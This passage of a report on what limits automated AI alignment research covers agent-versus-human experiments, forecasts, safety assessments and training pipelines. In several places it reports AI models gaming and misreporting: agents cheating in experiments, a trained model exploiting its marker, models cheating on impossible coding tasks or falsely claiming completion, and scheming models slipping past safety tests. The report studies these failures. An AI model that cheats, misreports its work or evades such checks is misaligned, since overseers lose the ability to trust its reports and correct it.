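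Sonnet 5 may have got a better result mainly because it searched directly on the model it was trying to improve, while the April team had moved a method from a tiny model to a large one. This suggests that agents can help align a large model even if their discoveries on small ones don't transfer. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that measured its success, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many problems besides these ten.

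Some agents in both experiments cheated, and the researchers excluded the cheating attempts they found.

### How fair the comparison with people was

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours, or about 32 hours of agent time, because five agents worked at once.

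The agents repeatedly saw how their ideas scored, but the human researchers never did, so they couldn't improve theirs. This is a serious handicap when one bad result can reduce the whole score to zero. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. The only human idea for power seeking also scored zero, because it reduced the model's general abilities too much. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

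The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the top score among many tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good but chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. That much luck could explain much of the difference on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%, but it couldn't explain the difference on jailbreaks, where the figures were 67% and 10%.

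For deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. These scores come from the benchmarks the agents had been working to improve, not the held-out ones.

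The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave to a plain question, using its own answers as examples. The human idea focused on questions where the model gave way under pressure. The agent's method used pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed just by contradicting everything. This is a clever refinement, but a researcher with the same opportunity to test and revise might also have found it.

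Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between agents and researchers. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. A fairer contest would give the researchers the same evaluator, computing power and 48 hours as the agents. It should also include people from the leading AI companies, who may be stronger than this group.

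The agents cost much less than human researchers. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The $4 covers only the use of the model, which is one reason it is so much lower than April's $22. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200, and five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. One human idea therefore costs more than a search through about 150 methods, excluding the computing power for training.

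In the April experiment, by contrast, the two researchers' 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at the same hourly rate, nearly as much as the agents' $18,000. The agents' advantage was that they worked about seven times as many hours for a similar cost and took only five days.

### Why starting directions helped in April but not in August

In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague place to start. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, for example, and that another give some training examples more weight than others. Nine agents that they ran without any suggestions quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

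In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't. Agents given an idea had to carry it out faithfully before they could change it or try something else. Both groups did about equally well.

The April directions probably helped because they differed from one another, not because they contained expert advice. Each agent got a general area to explore and had to find its own idea. During development, Wen and colleagues had also tried having Claude write many specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed, and the agents spent time on them instead of following up early results. The researchers' proposals in August were also specific, and when a whole team starts from the same proposal, its members aren't searching in different places.

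Chen and colleagues tested different starting ideas within a team, using jailbreaks. Some teams had no human idea, some shared one, and others had a different one for each of their five agents. They measured variety by sorting the methods into eight families and calculating the *entropy*, which is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams later fell to around 0.4 bits. The agents could see which methods were scoring well, so they soon moved to the same approach. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

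Losing variety did little harm in August, probably because the published techniques the agents relied on were good starting points that mainly needed refining. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. In April, most existing methods scored only about 0.2, so agents that stayed close to them missed a much better method. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two months, since the April comparison involved only one team of each kind.

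Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they forced agents to be more original. They ran two searches in which a model rejected any proposal it didn't consider surprising enough. In the Petri audit, the winning method for power seeking did much better than the winner of an ordinary search, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

Every run, with or without a researcher's idea, began with a survey of human-written papers. The experiment shows that a specific suggestion from an expert added little for agents that had already read the literature, but it doesn't show how they would have done without the human knowledge in those papers.

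### How much the agents gained from sharing

The August experiment also included runs that left out one or more sources of information. These runs bear more directly on whether research lacks reasoning or shared knowledge. All were attempts to reduce sycophancy in the same small model, and the table shows the best score from the first 150 methods.

| Forum | Literature survey | Internet | Share of the gap closed |
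|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Without the forum, the agents couldn't see one another's results, and their score fell by 6.2 points, or about a quarter. Among the runs without internet access, those with the survey scored 8.7 points higher than those without it. At face value, both kinds of sharing helped a lot, even though the agents were already very capable.

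But the table also shows a gain of 6.1 points from taking away the internet, almost exactly as large as the loss from removing the forum. It is hard to see why taking away the internet would help so much. Each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeating the same setup changed the score by more than these differences. The forum and the survey may therefore be very valuable or make no difference at all. We would learn far more from ten or more runs of each kind.

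Other single runs on the same failure produced larger differences. When Chen and colleagues allowed only the most basic kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the agents closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create any examples they liked. Allowing one more technique, which also compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction on methods, the agents closed 26.4%. Having the right kind of method available may therefore have mattered more than sharing findings, though an agent could learn about such a method from a survey.

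How agents share their findings may matter too. In April, Wen and colleagues tried a keyword-searchable database, a more advanced search tool, and a full copy of everyone's findings in each agent's workspace. The full copy worked best in these preliminary tests. An agent with a full copy can come across useful findings it wouldn't have thought to search for, as researchers who read widely do.

*IdeaAnchor* also separates knowledge from reasoning. It trained models on about 14,000 examples of how published papers grew out of earlier work. This training made the models better at seeing gaps and proposing new directions, while letting them look up more of the literature mostly made their proposals more detailed. Knowing the literature may therefore be necessary but not enough for a model to see what is missing from it. But the improvement was in judges' ratings of the ideas, and the 2025 study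 of ideas that were carried out shows how misleading such ratings can be.

People might depend more on shared results than agents do. An agent that can't see a colleague's result can often repeat the experiment within an hour, while a person might lose months. Even a precise measurement of the forum's value to agents wouldn't show how much human researchers would gain from better explanations.

### Experiment plans without a test score

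Both Anthropic experiments relied on a score that a computer could calculate thousands of times. Deciding which experiment to run first is a fuzzy task with no such score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make this decision. They collected about 360 project proposals from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme, and asked the model to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment for each.

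An expert can't mark the huge number of plans that a model writes during training. Ye and Benton therefore had a weaker model do most of the marking and learn from occasional comments by an expert. Without these comments, the plans improved at first, but then Haiku, the model being trained, learned to write plans that the marker scored highly, and the scores from the expert fell. Regularly retraining the marker on the expert's full comments solved this problem. Haiku then improved as much as it would have if the expert had marked every plan, but the expert had to mark only a tenth as many.

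The "expert" was another model, Claude Opus 4.5, because using people would have been too slow and expensive. The result therefore shows that a small amount of expert judgement can have a large effect in training, but not that Opus's judgement was right. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether those with higher marks led to better research.

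## The view that judging and absorbing results is the real limit

On a third view, progress in alignment research is limited because people still have to decide which questions deserve an answer, whether an answer is right and what it implies. AI models can give researchers more knowledge by teaching them and more results by reasoning for them, but on this view neither use helps much with those decisions.

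### Turning a worry into a question

David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives one version of this view in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He thinks five things determine how soon AI will take over a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. He uses these to sort research into four categories.

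| Category | Example from alignment | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Substantial automation of experiments by mid-2027, but not of a whole research cycle |
| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months |
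| D. Strategic judgment | Deciding what several kinds of evidence together imply about whether to trust a model | Automation last of all |

Formalization means turning a vague worry into a precise question that research can answer. One example is a worry about a model's persona, the character it seems to adopt. A persona could be defined as a state that the model keeps returning to, a hidden variable that affects many of its answers, or a group of similar activity patterns inside the network. Each definition leads to a different experiment. An AI assistant could run all three, but someone has to judge which definition captures the original worry.

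Africa thinks this limit holds back most of his team's research agendas. In three of the five, the researchers say they haven't found the right precise questions. He expects a model to be a useful sparring partner that can suggest 20 formalizations, but not to replace the person who picks one.

An example from biology shows how much can depend on the question. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a *Nature* feature about Anna Pertl, a doctoral student. She asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, how to attack a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Pertl and a colleague first spent nearly an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the protein clusters they wanted to attack for the drug. Overnight, it then read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which her colleagues had never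 considered. Without the correction, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that didn't exist. When Pertl later asked for strategies that fit the time and budget of a doctorate, the system found no viable hypothesis.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz had a similar experience. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* describes how Claude built a mathematically precise ecological model that experts found unremarkable until one specialist reframed the question. These are anecdotes, and Africa himself calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin.

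If he is right, faster execution makes the people who choose the questions more valuable. Suppose execution takes 60% of a project's time and formulating the question takes 40%. If models make execution 10 times faster and formulation twice as fast, the project takes 26% as long as before, and about three quarters of that time goes to formulation.

Africa therefore advises funders to pay for work in categories B and C, not A. He would invest heavily in senior researchers with good taste and in tools that let each of them direct more work, but he has little confidence in his advice to hire many of these researchers. His notes also record a partly contrary opinion from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who said there is a key shortage of people who can carry out ideas intelligently.

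### How the forecasts have held up

Africa seems to have been about right on the execution of specified tasks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised.

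Africa's numerical forecasts are harder to check. They extend a measure from METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long a person would take. He started from 14.5 hours in March and projected about 30, 48 or 96 hours by October, depending on how quickly models improved. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but that is too vague to distinguish between the three projections. Africa already thought in March that METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models.

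He was too cautious about mathematics. He tentatively expected well-scoped theoretical work to be automated 6 to 12 months after machine-learning experiments. Eight months later, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This mistake fits his general theory quite well, because mathematics has an unusually good way of checking results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic checking in formal languages removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and that other sciences must address their own validation bottlenecks to speed up similarly.

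His forecast about formalization and judgment runs until September 2027. So far, agents' research judgment looks weak. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to write papers good enough for a leading conference. They settled on a direction well before the evidence justified it and relied on small synthetic datasets or hand-picked examples. Their review process mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that human experts rejected outright. A more accurate review might have shown the agents that they needed a different approach instead of another revision. But this evidence comes from only two case studies.

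*rTaste* (2026) tested judgment more directly. Agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results, and the researchers compared these predictions with what happened. The agents were weak at judging their own proposals. Having a model work as a research team instead of a single researcher didn't measurably improve the proposals.

*rTaste* also cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That fits Africa's forecast, but companies may leave these decisions to people because they don't trust the agents, even if the agents would decide well.

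Africa concedes that taste might turn out to be a form of reasoning and search rather than a separate problem, in which case it could improve suddenly along with the rest. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 15 participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both.

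### Institutions that can use the research

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle to it than a lack of intelligence. The paper disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that a lack of AI capability holds the research back and alignment work will therefore speed up as models become more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

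An invented example shows why this would matter in such a short period. Suppose agents take three months to find a safer training method. The company then needs one month to get computing power for a full-size test, three months to reproduce the result and four months to agree to change how it trains its models, for a total of 11 months. If the agents become 10 times faster, the total falls only to 8.3 months. A company that began at the start of a six-month critical period would still finish after the period ended.

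Agents could also help with reproducing the result, so not every delay after the discovery is institutional. The argument is strongest for steps that wait for a person to decide something. Some barriers may also be easy to remove. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on models having too little context and too few tools, and responded with shared documents and better tooling. He took this as a sign that the company could still make easy gains. Better documents won't, however, persuade a company to delay a profitable model.

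### Errors that nobody catches

Even a well-run institution whose AI agents never sabotage anything could conclude that a dangerous model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a programme in which people and one generation of AI agents study how to align the next. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

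Such a programme might fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then people would know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing but wrong assessment. They trace this danger to fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People judge other fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what makes their answer right.

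Safety assessments depend on much harder judgements, because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it a real chance to, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings from inside the network, or experiments on small models deliberately made to misbehave. Someone must then decide how much these results reveal about the real model. Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

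If people misjudge research results, agents trained on their feedback will learn the same mistakes. Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later results corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A developer that wrongly trusts an advanced model might not get the chance to correct the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment research could be slower to automate than capabilities research, because some of its questions may have no test that is safe to run.

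Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI errors may be harder to catch, partly because training teaches agents to produce work that reviewers approve. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes before this training, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Afterwards it makes only 5 of those 80 but still makes the other 20, so the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 20%. The agent is no worse, because it makes no more hidden mistakes than before. But training would add hidden mistakes if the agent also learned to disguise the obvious ones, and people who rarely find an error may look less carefully.

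Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which gives the model under test a clue that it is being watched. A reviewer might not think to check the file names. Later, agents may rely on arguments or concepts that people can't follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

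Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both. Researchers caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The argument is about questions where the right answer is unknown, and nobody can measure the failure rate on those.

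Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical research, because people have a decent record of judging similar work in other sciences. Companies will also want AI that does good research in those sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve evaluation problems. These are good reasons to expect reliable individual experiments, but they are less reassuring about the final assessment, which combines many experiments into one judgement about a model unlike any before it.

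*Automation collapse* makes an earlier, related argument that people who validate automated alignment research by testing it will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, and that this work will be similar to what human-written methods require. The Anthropic experiments with automated researchers don't settle this, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

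### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But if they all assume the same theory of how models acquire their personas, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

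An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and ten papers each report an independent test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. A scheming model would pass all ten tests with probability 1 in 1,024, so if the model passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls from 50% to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

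Now suppose all the tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9.2%, which is more than 90 times the earlier result.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
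|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After five tests, more tests of the same kind hardly help, and they can never bring the probability below 9.1%. But after ten tests, an eleventh that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce it from 9.2% to 4.8%. Agents that can produce hundreds of papers are therefore much less useful here than one new kind of evidence.

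AI agents doing research may be more likely than human researchers to share assumptions, since copies of one model have the same weights and training. In Anthropic's August experiment, even agents that began with different ideas soon moved to the same approach. Human researchers also share methods and biases, so the difference is one of degree. Using models from several companies should help, though models trained on much the same text will still share some blind spots.

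Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing safety engineers' methods for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on one another. These maps can include only the connections that somebody has noticed, and new connections can appear suddenly. For example, if an agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

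### More output than people can review

The strain on human judgement is already visible outside alignment. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

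A longer list of hypotheses may just mean that people have more good ideas. Some of the delay also comes from physical experiments, where AI helps less, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Alignment researchers do most of their experiments on computers, so they may not develop the same backlog. Time spent checking is more likely to be a problem for them too.

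*Could AI slow science?* compares speeding up research output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the essay argues that progress stayed constant or slowed. That trend began well before AI and has several possible causes, but it shows that output is a poor measure of progress.

Software companies have been the first to reach the limit on human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. After about nine months of using the AI tool, developers were submitting twice as many proposed code changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more proposals to read and more code in each.

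The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is good evidence against a collapse in quality. But at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones from AI-written code. Counting reversals also wouldn't reveal whether anyone on the team understands a change that works.

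Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. Fewer comments could mean the code is better, or that other models now review it. In the second case, people learn even less about the code from review.

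Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert. Using AI for reasoning would then create a new bottleneck in passing knowledge from machines to people. The old bottleneck existed because researchers had too little time to explain their ideas. A model has plenty of time to explain its results, but there may be too many for people to absorb, however good the explanations are.

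### Knowing that a result is correct and understanding it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

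Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to read the original proof. A version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, came five days after the release. The same reader could finish it in about five weeks. Both versions establish the same fact, but a person has a realistic chance of learning something from the second. A short proof can still be baffling, though, and a reader can follow every line without seeing why the argument works.

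A computer check can show someone very quickly that a theorem is true, provided they have good reason to trust the checker and have made sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. It doesn't give them an understanding of the proof, which would let them explain which idea makes it work, predict where it would fail if an assumption changed, and use the idea on another problem.

Mathematicians can safely use a theorem before they understand its proof, because it holds in every case it covers, but an alignment experiment offers no such guarantee. Suppose an agent finds a training method that makes a small model much more honest on five benchmarks. The scores show how that model did on those benchmarks, but the developers want to know what the method will do to a more capable model in situations nobody has tested. To predict that, they need some idea of why the method works.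 Alignment researchers therefore often have to understand a result even to know whether they can rely on it.

People also need to understand results to choose what to study next. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that when researchers can hand any question to a model with a single prompt, they lose their sense of how difficult and valuable each question is. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. If easy and hard problems feel the same, people find it harder to recognise the few worth pursuing. A group that doesn't absorb its agents' results could therefore gradually lose the taste that Africa considers its scarcest resource.

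### When to trust an AI explanation

Models might close this gap themselves. A model that can prove a theorem can probably also explain it, answer questions and shorten the proof. The trials of AI tutors suggest that people can learn established material this way when they make an effort.

In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues propose a form of AI explanation called *compactification*. An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new papers that contain as much of what it had learned as possible. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, with better predictions earning a higher score. People could then check a few informative papers instead of thousands.

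This score rewards an accurate summary of the research, whether or not the research is right. If all the original papers share a false assumption, the highest-scoring compactification will repeat it. Papers that help another agent predict the conclusions may also be hard for a person to follow. Researchers could test this by having people make the predictions, but people couldn't make enough of them to provide all the feedback an agent needs in training.

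An explanation deserves more trust when it makes a prediction that its reader can check. Suppose a model's explanation is that a training method reduces deception by teaching the student model to answer the same way under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The method should then reduce deception very little when no one applies pressure. If an experiment shows that it works just as well in those cases, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The reader learns much more about whether the explanation is true from this test than from finding it clear.

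Trust in an explanation also depends on how developers trained the model that wrote it. A model trained to satisfy readers may learn to write explanations that merely feel satisfying. It would be better to reward it for how well readers then predict new results, and to have a different model look for faults. In mathematics, an explanation can link each step to a part of the proof that a computer has checked, so a mistake in the explanation doesn't put the theorem in doubt. A mistake is more serious in alignment, because the explanation may be part of the evidence that a model is safe.

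Omissions are especially hard to catch. A person can usually check whether a gap that a model points out in an argument is real, but has nothing specific to check if the model reports no gaps. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could measure this weakness, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The teams would learn which errors escape detection, but only among those the first team thought to hide.

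Another approach tests the people instead of the explanation. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the group responsible for it. The group must explain the work without AI assistance. At least one member must understand each key part, though nobody has to understand all of it. If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and delay any release that depends on it, until it can pass. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

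Audits would give researchers a reason to use models as tutors for their own results, and auditors could sample the work without reading all of it. The group needs to know a project's design, code and process thoroughly and its findings well, but it doesn't have to explain a model's behavior any better than the rest of the industry can. It could therefore pass an audit on a new alignment method and still be unable to predict whether the method will work on the next model.

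## What this means for funding people and training programmes

Funders have to decide how much to spend on the *human pipeline* (the courses, fellowships, mentors and grants that turn newcomers into working researchers) before anyone knows which bottleneck matters most. They also have to guess how long people will stay useful after training, because models may overtake many of them within a few years.

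### What a funder would buy on each view

A funder who thinks the bottleneck is spreading knowledge would pay for courses, mentors' time, AI tutors and people who write up other researchers' ideas. One who thinks it is reasoning would pay for computing power, AI agents and benchmarks for the agents to work on. On the third view, the money should go to experienced people who can choose questions and review results, which is close to David Africa's advice to back senior researchers with good taste.

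Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, supports the third view for science in general. It identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. It also calls for new ways to give scientists access to agents, prepare datasets for them and keep peer review working. Google DeepMind builds such agents, so it has an interest in predicting many new ideas, but it has little reason to exaggerate how hard they will be to check.

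The three purchases depend on one another. Suppose a search by agents costs $1,000 and produces one result worth checking, and an experienced researcher paid $150 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's August experiment, needs 20 hours to check it. Each checked result then costs $4,000, so $400,000 pays for 100.

| Change | Cost of a checked result | Results for $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 100 |
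| Agents cost a tenth as much | $3,100 | 129 |
| Checking takes half as long | $2,500 | 160 |
| Both | $1,600 | 250 |

With these invented prices, a tool that halves checking time is worth more than free agents, which would raise the total only to 133.

The table also assumes that the funder can hire as many reviewers as it wants. If experienced people have only 1,000 hours a year to spare, they can check 50 results, and the funder can usefully spend the remaining half of the budget only on making reviewers faster or training more of them. So even a funder who thinks agents will do most of the research may have a reason to pay for training.

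### Bergal's case for recruiting people

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a *capacity building* team that tries to get more talented people to work on preventing global catastrophes. The team now works mostly on AI. It gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff are a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours (a career-advice organisation) and Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley).

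In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues for this spending as a member of the team. She starts from a multiplier argument. If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to the problem, you nearly double what you would have achieved alone. The argument depends on how good your own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people.

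AI adds a third condition, because the friend's career in research may be short. Suppose recruiting someone takes three months of your time, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If the recruit then works for 40 years, each month you spend recruiting produces 16 months of work on average. If models overtake the recruit after 15 months of useful work, each month you spend produces only half a month on average, and you would do better to continue your own research. Recruiting would then be worthwhile only if more than one attempt in five succeeded.

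Bergal goes further and argues that many of the newest hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could be founders or early employees of capacity-building organisations, and would achieve more there. Bergal offers this as an intuition, without a rigorous way of comparing the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of those people could do it, but that those who could should strongly consider it. He also found it very unclear whether MATS's or Redwood's approach to increasing technical research had worked better.

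Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little capacity building, but he would put more emphasis on having researchers do it alongside their own work. If the problem is passing on knowledge, that seems the better plan. A researcher who leaves to run a programme starts with some current knowledge, but it will go out of date, while one who mentors a few people each year while still doing research keeps learning things to pass on.

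### What the 2023 survey can and cannot support

Bergal's main evidence that people can be persuaded is a 2023 survey. The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Without being shown a list, 60% named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing got 11%.

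Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves. Respondents knew who was asking, so the team's grantees may have been on their minds. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before many people entered AI safety without first joining the effective altruism movement.

Another problem is that most of the people surveyed had stayed in the field. Suppose 100 students attend a retreat and five of them enter the field. All five might name the retreat, and the survey would have no record of the other 95. The survey can show that successful people often passed through these programmes, but the multiplier argument depends on how often the programmes succeed, which the survey can't show.

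Someone who names an influence might have done the same thing without it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that knowing people in Oxford who took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months. Gaining six months is useful if time is short, but it adds much less than a whole career would.

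A better test would use programmes that have more good applicants than places. Organisers could choose at random among applicants just above and below the usual cut-off, then compare what the admitted and rejected applicants were doing two years later. This would measure the programme's effect on borderline applicants, though not on the strongest ones.

### Contacts and encouragement more than knowledge

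Bergal collected accounts from nine people now working in the field, and all nine credited people they had met. This suggests that training programmes don't work mainly by teaching. If they did, a good AI tutor could do much of their job at low cost.

Adam Kaufman of Redwood thinks a conversation with Shlegeris at a student retreat probably got him his job. Gabriel Wu of OpenAI said that students in Harvard's AI safety group "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind already knew some of the researchers that 80,000 Hours introduced him to, but hadn't had the initiative to contact them. His call with 80,000 Hours also persuaded him to stop looking for certainty about his career and try some things. Personal grants meant Marius Hobbhahn no longer worried about whether safety research was financially responsible. MATS then gave him time to work out a research agenda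 and introduced him to the first members of Apollo.

Some of the nine mentioned learning. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, listed a reading group that introduced him to the ideas of several alignment researchers, and Nanda valued an internship for teaching him real skills. But learning usually came with something else, such as a mentor, a job offer or a group of friends who took the problem seriously.

Bergal chose these people and says the selection is partly cherry-picked. People may also remember events more easily than study, recalling the retreat where they decided to change careers but not the many evenings of reading that made them useful in the new one. In the survey, only 2% of respondents named SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, and 2% named an online course in AI safety. But both were new, so this is weak evidence that teaching doesn't matter.

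The accounts point to an obstacle that isn't well described as a shortage of either reasoning or knowledge. Somebody can understand the field's problems and have good ideas, yet never apply for a position. An AI tutor can't introduce a student to a future employer, or invite them to an expensive workshop and so show them that other people think they are worth the money. It might still help indirectly, because a student who has already learned the basics from a model can spend a week with a mentor on questions that only the mentor can answer, including those that draw on tacit knowledge.

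### Whether newcomers can keep up with models

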